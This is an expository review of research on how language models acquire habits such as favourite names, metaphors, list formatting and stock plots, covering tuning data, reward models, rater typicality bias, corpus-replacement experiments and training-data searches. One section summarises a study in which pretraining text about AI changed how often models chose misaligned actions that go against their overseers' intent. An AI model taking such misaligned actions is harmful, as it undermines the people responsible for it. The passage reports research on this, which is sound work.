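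The amount of tuning may matter even more. To save money, the team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Google's original Flan-T5, which was fully tuned, scored 0.44 for the framing effect, well within OLMo's range, while the team's versions averaged 0.11. For in-group bias, the scores were 0.90 and 0.19. The original OLMo, fully tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02 for loss aversion, so that pattern is fragile too. Light tuning leaves a model closer to its base, so the experiment probably understates the effect of instruction data. The best reason to take the replication seriously is that its fully tuned models do not have this problem.

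Writing style seems to depend more on the tuning data than these biases do. When Sun and colleagues tuned two base models on the same dialogues, a classifier had difficulty telling their writing apart. A base model may therefore keep its way of making decisions even after tuning replaces most of its phrasing.

### The same design with reward models

RLHF scores a chatbot's answers with a *reward model*, which developers usually build by further training a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model keeps some of the original language model's preferences, the chatbot may learn a habit that no rater asked for.

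Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". With about 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed much the same.

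Most of the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models disappeared after training on roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs from another dataset. However, reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The base versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way, which suggests that at least part of the difference between them was there after pretraining. Meta's and Google's own tuning could also have contributed, because the reward models were trained from instruction-tuned versions.

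*RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models rated text by their own base model, or by its relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. The effect held when the comparison separated the reward models by training data. Two developers who build reward models from the same open model could therefore push their chatbots toward the same habits, even if they hired different raters.

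### How a taste for familiar text sharpens a habit

Preference training can also strengthen a pattern simply because it was already common. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that this results from *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to read as more truthful.

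Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* before preference training, and *q*(*y*) the probability afterwards. Familiar text tends to have a high probability under a model trained on a very large corpus, so log *p*(*y*) can stand in for familiarity. Suppose that the reward an answer receives is

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* log *p*(*y*),

where *u*(*y*) is how good the answer really is and *α* is the weight that raters give to familiarity. RLHF looks for the *q* that maximises

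average reward − *β* × KL(*q*, *p*).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. This problem has a known solution, in which *q*(*y*) is proportional to

*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*).

Putting the reward into this formula turns the familiarity term into another power of *p*, because exp((*α*/*β*) log *p*(*y*)) equals *p*(*y*) raised to the power *α*/*β*. So *q*(*y*) is proportional to

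*p*(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(*u*(*y*) / *β*).

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels, leaving the old distribution raised to the power *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*. This power is above one whenever raters favour familiar text at all.

Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and *α* equals *β*, so *γ* is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most likely answer has become more likely, although no rater thought it better than the others. A higher power would produce the kind of jump imagined earlier for the names Elias and Clara.

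On this account, the raters cause the concentration, and the model's earlier training determines which answer is most common. The concentration would be an artifact of the ratings, since it would disappear if *α* were zero. But if most people prefer familiar text, the concentration would persist across any set of human ratings, and only the most common answer would change with the corpus.

### Evidence that raters prefer the familiar

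To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of *α* were 0.57 and 0.65 for the two models, with standard errors of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above the mean than when it was one below.

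They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability. The rates ranged from about 52% to 62%. These results are weaker evidence about human taste because the pairs were not matched for correctness and, in one dataset, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers.

The size of the effect on a trained model is harder to judge, because the derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the log probability of the whole answer, while the test that estimates *α* uses the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. If *β* is 0.1, *γ* is then about 1.06, and answers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 51%, 30% and 19%. For an answer of a single token, the average and the total are the same, so with the same *β*, *γ* would be 6.7 and the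 favourite's share would rise from 50% to 97%. The theory might therefore explain a favourite one-word answer better than a stock plot, provided that raters' preferences in long answers also apply to very short ones.

Even a power of 6.7 looks too small for some cases. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that a tuned model asked for a uniformly random choice can favour one option by odds of more than a million to one. If a base model preferred that option two to one, raising those odds to the power of 6.7 would give only about a hundred to one.

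Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt rather than the ratings. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The tuned models had evidently kept many of the alternatives. But that would also be true if something other than the raters had made the models concentrate on one answer, so the remedy's success does little to confirm that the raters were the cause.

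### Objections to the typicality account

Raising probabilities to a power makes the favourite answer more common but can never replace it with another equally good one. Yet tuning appears to have changed Olmo 3's favourite metaphor for time from a thief to a river. Something else must have caused that change, such as the instruction examples or a real preference for rivers among the raters. Preference training usually follows SFT, so it would sharpen the favourites the model has after SFT.

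Models lose much of their variety before their answers are rated. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that SFT on answers from two teacher models removed most of Olmo 3's variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the range of meanings in a model's output narrows as the model fits its fine-tuning data more closely, and that adding examples narrows it further. If the examples cover a narrower range than the pretraining text, imitating them well is enough to narrow the output.

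The preference data for Olmo 3 also does not fit easily with a theory about human taste, because most pairs contrast a large model's answer with a small model's, and a GPT model judged some of the others. DPO on such pairs still reduced variety considerably in one line of models, although variety rose slightly on a few mathematics and coding tasks. The larger model's answers may have been more typical, which would reduce variety in the same way without any bias in human raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to cause collapse, whatever the preference data contains.

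Models now often do the rating, so it matters whether they share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used 7-billion-parameter models from two families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, both to write short stories and to judge them. Tuning made the stories more predictable. Measured with an unrelated base model, they were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo 2 and about 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, and nearly all of this change came with SFT. But when asked which of two stories was better, the tuned models chose the more predictable one hardly more often than the base models did. The estimated increase was below one percentage point for every judge, and the data rule out an increase of more than about five points, even for pairs that differed widely in predictability. The study tested only small models from two families as judges, and it doesn't show what people prefer.

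Their follow-up also raises a problem for the human evidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, and could not do so reliably. Sampling at a higher temperature gave less predictable stories, but some contradicted themselves. When the two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six. A rater who favours probable text may therefore just be avoiding flawed text. Zhang and colleagues matched their pairs for correctness, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or coherence, so their estimate of *α* may partly reflect real differences in quality.

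A more direct test would be to train two models on preference data that differs only in how often the more familiar answer wins. If the typicality account is right, the model trained on data where that answer wins less often should keep more of the variety in its outputs.

### Tracing a reward model's preferences to its data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this kind of change to the preference data for five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They first measured how strongly four reward models favoured each feature. The models came from the Llama and Gemma families and had all been trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork. For each test pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed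 mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature.

On average, reward models and chatbots acting as judges disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

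Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn from these imbalances to treat lists and jargon as signs of quality. But the jargon imbalance is small, so if it is the source, training must have amplified it considerably.

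The team took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as needless jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original preferences, so the new pairs trained the reward model to score answers with that feature lower. After this further training, its disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Its scores on a general reward-model benchmark barely changed.

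This shows that preference data can largely correct some of these biases, but not that the original imbalances caused them. New examples that penalize jargon would reduce a reward model's preference for it even if that preference came from the base model. Testing the cause would require balancing the original pairs and retraining the reward model from the start. The team also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and these may account for some of the improvement. They did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so the effect on chatbots' writing remains untested.

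With lists, however, the reward models and people both preferred the version with a list about 90% of the time, and after the correction the models agreed with people slightly less than before. A chatbot's habit of writing lists may therefore be an accurate response to the ratings, and training on ratings from new people with the same taste would produce it again.

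## Experiments that change the pretraining text

If a habit comes from the pretraining text, a model trained in the same way on different text should lack it. Training such a model is the most direct test of whether the text causes the habit. The fine-tuning experiments can't provide this test, because they all start from base models pretrained on much the same web pages.

The test is rare, mainly because it is expensive. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that is $50,000 per model, so comparing two corpora with three seeds each would cost about $300,000. By contrast, *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building a 340-million-parameter hobby model for about $80. But a model that small may not write well enough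 to have the habits that people notice in chatbots.

Removing every source of a pattern is also hard. A keyword filter can find "time is a river" but will miss a poem about the current of the years, and a model might learn to compare time to a river from either.

### Filtered corpora in linguistics

Linguists developed training on filtered text to study whether a model needs to see a grammatical construction in order to learn it. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues removed particular constructions from a corpus and trained small models on the rest. One filter removed sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are here". The researchers tested whether the model still preferred "are" to "is" in such sentences. Across a wide range of constructions,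 the models did surprisingly well without direct examples.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the pretraining text. These phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. A model trained on the remaining text still learned to prefer this word order to scrambled versions of it. Further filtering suggested that it had generalised from more common phrases, such as "a few days".

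The preference depended on sentences that nobody had thought to remove with the first of these filters, so someone who stopped there might have concluded that it didn't depend on the corpus. The same could easily happen with a metaphor or a plot, where it is even less clear which texts count as related.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Replacing the whole corpus avoids having to find each source. In the largest experiment of this kind, Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Its modern twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages.

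The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. So a model can acquire much of its general competence without the web, and both models should be capable enough for their other behavior to be compared.

The twins differ in more than the period of their text. Talkie's corpus depends on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns scanned pages into text and makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary OCR text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The mix of genres also differs, since patents are rare on the web and product reviews did not exist in 1930. If a habit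 appears only in the web-trained twin, the cause could be modern culture, the kinds of pages on the web, chatbot text in the later web crawls, or cleaner spelling.

A habit that appears in both models would be easier to interpret, because their corpora share little beyond the English language and the older parts of its culture. Such a habit is unlikely to come from web text or chatbots.

This inference assumes that the corpus contains only old text. Later text can get in when a catalogue misdates a book, or when a modern edition adds an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of the model with 7 billion parameters could still give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations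 and the division of Germany. Such leaks are a serious problem when testing whether a model can predict the future. They probably matter less when studying a metaphor the model favours, because a few stray documents can teach a model a fact but are unlikely to shape most of its answers.

The chat version of talkie is much less suitable for the comparison. Its makers first tuned it on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other period works, but then used Claude models as judge and conversation partner. The smaller version's lists show how such a judge can affect a model's output. The twin has no chat version. The team offers it on its Hugging Face account, talkie-lm, only as a base model "for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models". Anyone who wants to compare the two as assistants would have to tune both in the same way, ideally without a modern model's help.

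### What the pair has shown so far

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the pair to test how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Their benchmark has 866 questions, nearly all with answers from texts of the period. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave the real answer with those it gave several wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the real answer the highest probability.

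| Type of question | Talkie, base | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing to a set subject and context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

With architecture and compute held fixed, changing the corpus made a large difference to which wording a model assigned high probability. This was expected, but the experiment cleanly measures an effect for which comparisons between developers provide only suggestive evidence. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because recent language models wrote many of the wrong answers, and the twin may have favoured them because it was trained on modern text, possibly including chatbot text.

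Underwood and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell authentic historical passages from passages that language models had written. They used it to score models' free answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means indistinguishable from period prose. Talkie's base version scored 32.6 and its chat version 32.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7, and the much older Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.7. Underwood and colleagues conclude that "no model fully escapes a shared LLM style".

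If a model that has seen hardly any modern text shares a style with chatbots, the training objective and the way models generate text would be serious candidates for the cause. But talkie's low score has more mundane possible explanations. The base version rarely gave a usable answer (it scored 1.5 out of 100 on filling in missing text), and a rambling passage can look inauthentic without resembling a chatbot's writing. The score also falls when a passage departs from the pattern of authentic passages in any direction. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 scored 88.4, so next-token prediction doesn't inevitably give a model a recognisable style. Underwood and colleagues did not include the modern twin in this part of the study, though it would have been the most helpful comparison.

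At least one person has tried to compare the pair on a behavioural tendency. In *Talkie May 1 Retrospective*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, bigsnarfdude (2026) tested how often the models changed their answers to 30 multiple-choice questions when the prompt cited an authority. When the authority was the medical journal *The Lancet*, talkie's base version changed five answers (17%) and the twin changed two (7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

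Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the pair's favourite names, metaphors or plots. It would be fairly easy to make, since both models are available and the metaphor prompts that Fortier and colleagues gave to other base models need no tuning. The comparison would show whether both models concentrate on one image and whether it is the same image. If both did so equally strongly but with different images, the concentration would not depend on web text, but the choice of image would depend on the corpus. If both favoured the river, old and widespread human usage would be a good explanation, and the next step would be to count river metaphors in writing from the period. As of April 2026, Levine and colleagues had not released their corpus, so an outsider would have to use another archive.

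### Other models with a cutoff date

One pair of models can't show whether a result is peculiar to one corpus, but other historical models provide partial replications. *TypewriterLM*, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens. Its developers also tried to keep modern influence out of its tuning by allowing only words from historical documents in the example answers. This would exclude "smartphone", but the model could still learn from the examples to favor lists or lighthouses, because the words for them are old.

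*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, along with a modern comparison model of similar size. It also describes Ranke-4B, a set of models with 4 billion parameters, 80 billion training tokens and cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese. Models in other languages are especially useful for testing claims about the training objective. If next-token prediction alone makes models settle on one answer, it should also do so in Polish and Classical Chinese, though the answer may differ.

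Models with recent cutoffs are enough to test whether chatbot text is responsible for a habit, so a researcher doesn't need models trained only on century-old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists two families of such models, which economists and computer scientists built so that forecasting models wouldn't have knowledge of the future. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. A habit that is already strong in a model with a 2019 cutoff can't have come from ChatGPT. If a habit first appears in versions that include text from 2023 and 2024, chatbot text becomes a likely cause, although much else on the web changed in those years. TiMaGPT is a poor choice for studying fiction because it was trained only on Wikipedia and news.

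Asking an ordinary chatbot to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute for changing the pretraining text. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts don't reliably remove knowledge from later years. They are even less likely to remove a habit that the model has no explicit knowledge of.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues changed only one kind of pretraining text, whereas replacing a whole corpus changes many things at once. They wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems that behave badly. They call a choice *misaligned* if it goes against what the people in charge of the system intend.

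One study compared four models with the same architecture, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text after a list of blocked terms was used to remove material about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text, which was replaced with repeated documents from the remainder. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, lectures and stories. In one model's synthetic documents the AI chose the misaligned action, and in the other's it chose the aligned one.

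To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They based 2,671 of these on articles and other online material about AI safety, and wrote synthetic documents to match those scenarios. The other 1,503, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
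|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect. On the article questions, this was partly because the synthetic documents covered the same situations as the test, averaging about 2,800 aligned documents per question. But the effect was nearly as large on the textbook questions, so the model learned something more general than the answers. The synthetic style can't explain the effect, because the misaligned examples were also synthetic and did not reduce misaligned choices.

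The evidence that bad examples make models worse is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time, so even the model trained with added bad examples showed no overall preference for misaligned actions.

The filtered model gives better evidence about ordinary web text, since it made misaligned choices 14 to 18 points less often. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the unfavourable, so the result doesn't show that the unfavourable discussion was the cause. The filtered model was also trained on more repeated text. A useful control would be a model trained without an equally large but unrelated topic, such as sport.

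Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on aligned examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The effect of pretraining had persisted through more than two million tuning examples. But the model pretrained on misaligned examples now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to target. If so, the effect of the pretraining text changed direction depending on whether tuning followed. This kind of interaction can show up in a grid of models but not in a comparison of base models.

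The timing of the added text made only a small difference. Continuing to train a finished base model on one billion tokens, half of them aligned examples, reduced misaligned choices after tuning to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when aligned examples were used throughout pretraining. Some experiments therefore need much less compute, because a researcher can take an existing base model and add text about lighthouses at the end. But such an experiment can only show that the added text is enough to produce a habit. To show that existing models got the habit that way, a researcher would have to remove the text and train again from the start.

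No one seems to have done this for a stylistic habit or a stock plot in a model of this size. The study by Tice and colleagues comes closest, and its filter shows that a broad theme can be removed from hundreds of billions of tokens.

### How much two runs differ by chance

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so their error bars show how much the results vary with the wording of the prompt, not with the training seed. If the misalignment rate has a standard deviation of *s* between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. The 14-point effect of filtering is at least twice that only if *s* is below about 5 points. By that standard, the 36-point effect of adding aligned examples would be convincing even if *s* were 12 points, but the six-point effect of adding misaligned ones would be convincing only if *s* were about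 2 points or less.

Tice and colleagues justify using single runs by citing *PolyPythias* (2025), in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. The seed set both the initial parameters and the order of the training text. Training was mostly similar across seeds, though a few runs were outliers.

The PolyPythias results are reassuring about benchmark scores and the general course of training, but less so about opinions and favourite words. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases varied widely between seeds even when general knowledge hardly changed. Finding *s* for a habit requires measuring that habit in several runs. Since the PolyPythias models are public, anyone could do this for simple habits such as a preferred metaphor for time.

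The cause of a habit may also vary between training runs. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists of random numbers and found they could change a model's stated favourite animal by leaving certain numbers out of the training signal. Which numbers worked best depended on the seed and the order of the data, even with the same training recipe. This case is rather artificial, but it suggests that removing particular text may have an effect in one run and not in the next.

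*DataDecide*, by Magnusson and colleagues (2025), presents models trained on 25 different corpora, with three seeds and sizes up to 1 billion parameters. It is meant to help developers use small models to choose training data. In about 80% of comparisons between two corpora, the one that gave better results with 150 million parameters also did so with 1 billion.

Some of the suite's 25 corpora are versions of a single dataset with one source left out, such as Reddit or the Flan instruction collection. A researcher could therefore check whether a phrase that models overuse becomes rarer without Reddit, and whether the change is larger than the difference between seeds. But most of the corpora are collections of web pages, with many pages in common. A habit that appears in models trained on each of the 25 could still come from web text, so the suite is better for tracing a habit to one source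 than for showing that training data didn't cause it.

### Reading the result of an ablation

If a researcher removes one source of text, trains again, and finds the habit unchanged, the source may be irrelevant, or the remaining text may contain another source that is enough to produce the habit on its own. The invented numbers below show how often a model compares time to a river after training on four versions of a corpus.

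| | Self-help pages kept | Self-help pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry kept | 60% | 57% |
| Poetry removed | 58% | 5% |

When two sources in the pretraining text can each produce the same habit, removing only one has almost no effect, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. The habit's dependence on them shows only when both are removed. Ten possible sources give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. It is more practical to remove all the suspected sources at once and, if the habit disappears, put them back one at a time.

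A habit's disappearance can also mislead, because the removed text may have taught the model when to show the habit while the habit's content came from elsewhere. For instance, a model might learn from poems to compare time to a river, but learn from advice columns to write in the friendly voice that uses such comparisons. Removing the advice columns would make the river comparison rare even if none of them had contained it. The filtered model in the study by Tice and colleagues may be an example. It had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, and as they point out, it was probably ignorant of the considerations that could lead an AI to misbehave. It may have made fewer misaligned choices partly because it didn't see the point of the misaligned option.

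Replacing a pattern is often more informative than deleting it. A researcher could change every Elias in the corpus to Clara without changing the amount of text, the topics or the plots. If the model then calls its heroes Clara as often as it used to call them Elias, the name came from the corpus, and something the swap didn't change makes the model repeat it. If Elias persists, the swap missed a source, perhaps in the tuning data. If no name dominates any more, the old name's associations must have mattered, since Clara appeared in the edited corpus exactly as often as Elias had in the original.

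## Searches of training data for the source of a habit

Before removing text from a corpus, a researcher has to decide which text to suspect. Searching a model's training data takes far less compute than training a new model, and it can narrow a suspicion about "web text" to a list of documents. But outsiders can search only published data, which excludes the tuning data of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they usually study the Olmo models.

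### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading several trillion tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index called a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of "lighthouse keeper" are next to one another in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. With 4.6 trillion tokens, that takes about 42 halvings. The positions of the first and last matches in the list give the count. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) describe an index of this kind in *Infini-gram*.

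OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues presented in 2025, uses the same index to compare an Olmo model's answer with the model's training data. In a few seconds, it finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them.

The tool is good at finding copied passages and the source of an odd fact. It is less useful for tracing habits, because it examines one answer at a time and a habit is a rate over many answers. Two lighthouse stories may also share no unusual phrase, and a first name alone is too short to be a distinctive match. The tool's developers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

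The alternative is to count a word in thousands of a model's answers, count it again in each possible source, and compare the rates.

### The lighthouse stories

Hamilton and Mimno searched training data for the source of the stories about Elias and his lighthouse. They gave four models five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Another model listed the first names, settings and professions in each story. A statistical procedure then picked out a core of 11 very frequent words from those that at least half of the models used: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven professions such as keeper and clockmaker, and the lighthouse. At least one core word appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

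All four models often wrote about lighthouses, but they did not share a usual name for the hero. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude nine times. GPT's usual name was "Mara" and Olmo's was "Elara", which fits the earlier evidence that default names differ between model families. The 88.3% therefore partly combines different models' usual names. The lighthouse is the better example of a shared habit, although its rate also varied, from 1,328 per million words for GPT to 9,012 for Claude.

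The first possible source was published fiction. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021 (2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7). Amateur writers don't favour these words either. Of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, 235 (0.09%) mentioned a lighthouse. At most 1.4% of the forum's stories contained any of the 11 words, based on the sum of the counts for each word. The forum's writers were answering specific prompts, though, and a person asked simply to "write a story" might choose differently.

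Hamilton and Mimno next turned to web text, training a classifier to pick out the fiction among the roughly 3.9 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Some core words were about twice as common in the fiction as in the other documents, but still far rarer than in the models' stories. In a test, about a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction were something else, an error that could hide a twofold difference in word frequency but not one of several hundredfold.

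The last source was Olmo 3's tuning data, in which the classifier found 78,958 stories. The other three developers have not published their tuning data, so the fairest comparison is with Olmo's own stories rather than the average of all four models. The table gives occurrences per million words for some of the core words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in tuning data | Olmo's own stories |
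|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| clockmaker | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 27 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The evidence that Olmo's habits come from the tuning data is stronger for names than for the lighthouse. Elara, the name Olmo uses most, hardly appears in novels or on the web but is about 90 times as common in the tuning stories as in web fiction. The tuning stories mention lighthouses only about twice as often as novels do, while Olmo mentions them 194 times as often as the tuning stories. Olmo uses the word "conductor" less often than any of the sources do, and it is a core word because of the other models.

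In total, 3,053 of the tuning stories (about 3.9%) contained a core word. A model that reproduced its tuning stories in proportion would almost always write stories without one, so frequency in the training data doesn't explain the habit.

### Which tuning data?

A core word appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. Hamilton and Mimno take this as a sign that the later stages matter more. Their abstract also says that the words occur in preference data "likely to have been used by all current models", which is a guess about three developers that keep their data private.

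The first claim is also uncertain. By number, about 70% of the stories with a core word are in the SFT data, because that stage has by far the most stories. The high share in the RL data comes almost entirely from one dataset of instructions with several constraints, which accounts for about 337 of the 370 stories. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts, so it may never have been trained to imitate the stories stored with the RL data.

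Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair of the DPO data, but the rejected answers also affect what the model learns. If lighthouses appeared in 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, training on the pairs would do little to make the model write about them, whereas 8% of preferred answers and 2% of rejected ones would make it write about them more. Peng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers for the "not X, but Y" construction, and anyone could do the same for lighthouses because these pairs are public.

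Overall frequency may also be the wrong quantity to measure. A language model learns which text follows which request, and most of the tuning stories answer requests unlike "write a story". Hamilton and Mimno found that many of these stories were based on Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 200 of the 78,958 stories answer a bare request and that 100 of those feature a lighthouse. Lighthouse stories would then be 0.13% of the total but half of the relevant examples, and a model that imitated its data perfectly would answer half of all bare requests with one. The actual lighthouse stories were concentrated in the more generic topics. Sorting the tuning stories by request would show whether ordinary imitation is enough to explain the habit, and Hamilton and Mimno have released the list of documents needed to do this.

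Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished model, so another easy check would be to send the five requests to Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints. If the lighthouse were already in half the stories after SFT, the DPO and RL data could not be its main source. It would also help to test the Olmo 3 versions that skipped SFT and DPO.

### The safety conjecture

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment training may teach models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Many of the tuning stories contain one or the other, so a model might fall back on the "safest" stories it knows. They leave this untested, as a question for future work.

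Some evidence supports the premise. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Walsh, 2026) analysed over 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that more than a third involved fiction, with users especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection that also supplied about three quarters of the stories in Olmo's tuning data, so the finding isn't independent confirmation.

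Even if models do avoid adult and copyrighted material, that wouldn't explain why they write about a lighthouse rather than a farm or a railway station. About 96% of the tuning stories contain no core word, and thousands of those must be free of such material. Raters' typicality bias could strengthen an existing preference, but it would not create one. A direct test would be to tune one copy of the base model with the adult and copyrighted material removed and another with it left in, then compare their stories. If the conjecture is right, the first copy, which never had anything to avoid, should write fewer lighthouse stories.

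Later papers have described the result as firmer than it is. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* calls the study "an end-to-end attribution of a slop pattern to its source training documents". Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cite it as tracing the recurring names and settings to preference data. They are more careful about their own study, which compares stories by four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. After tuning, the stories moved between topics in more uniform ways, but Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their design which data or rewards were responsible.

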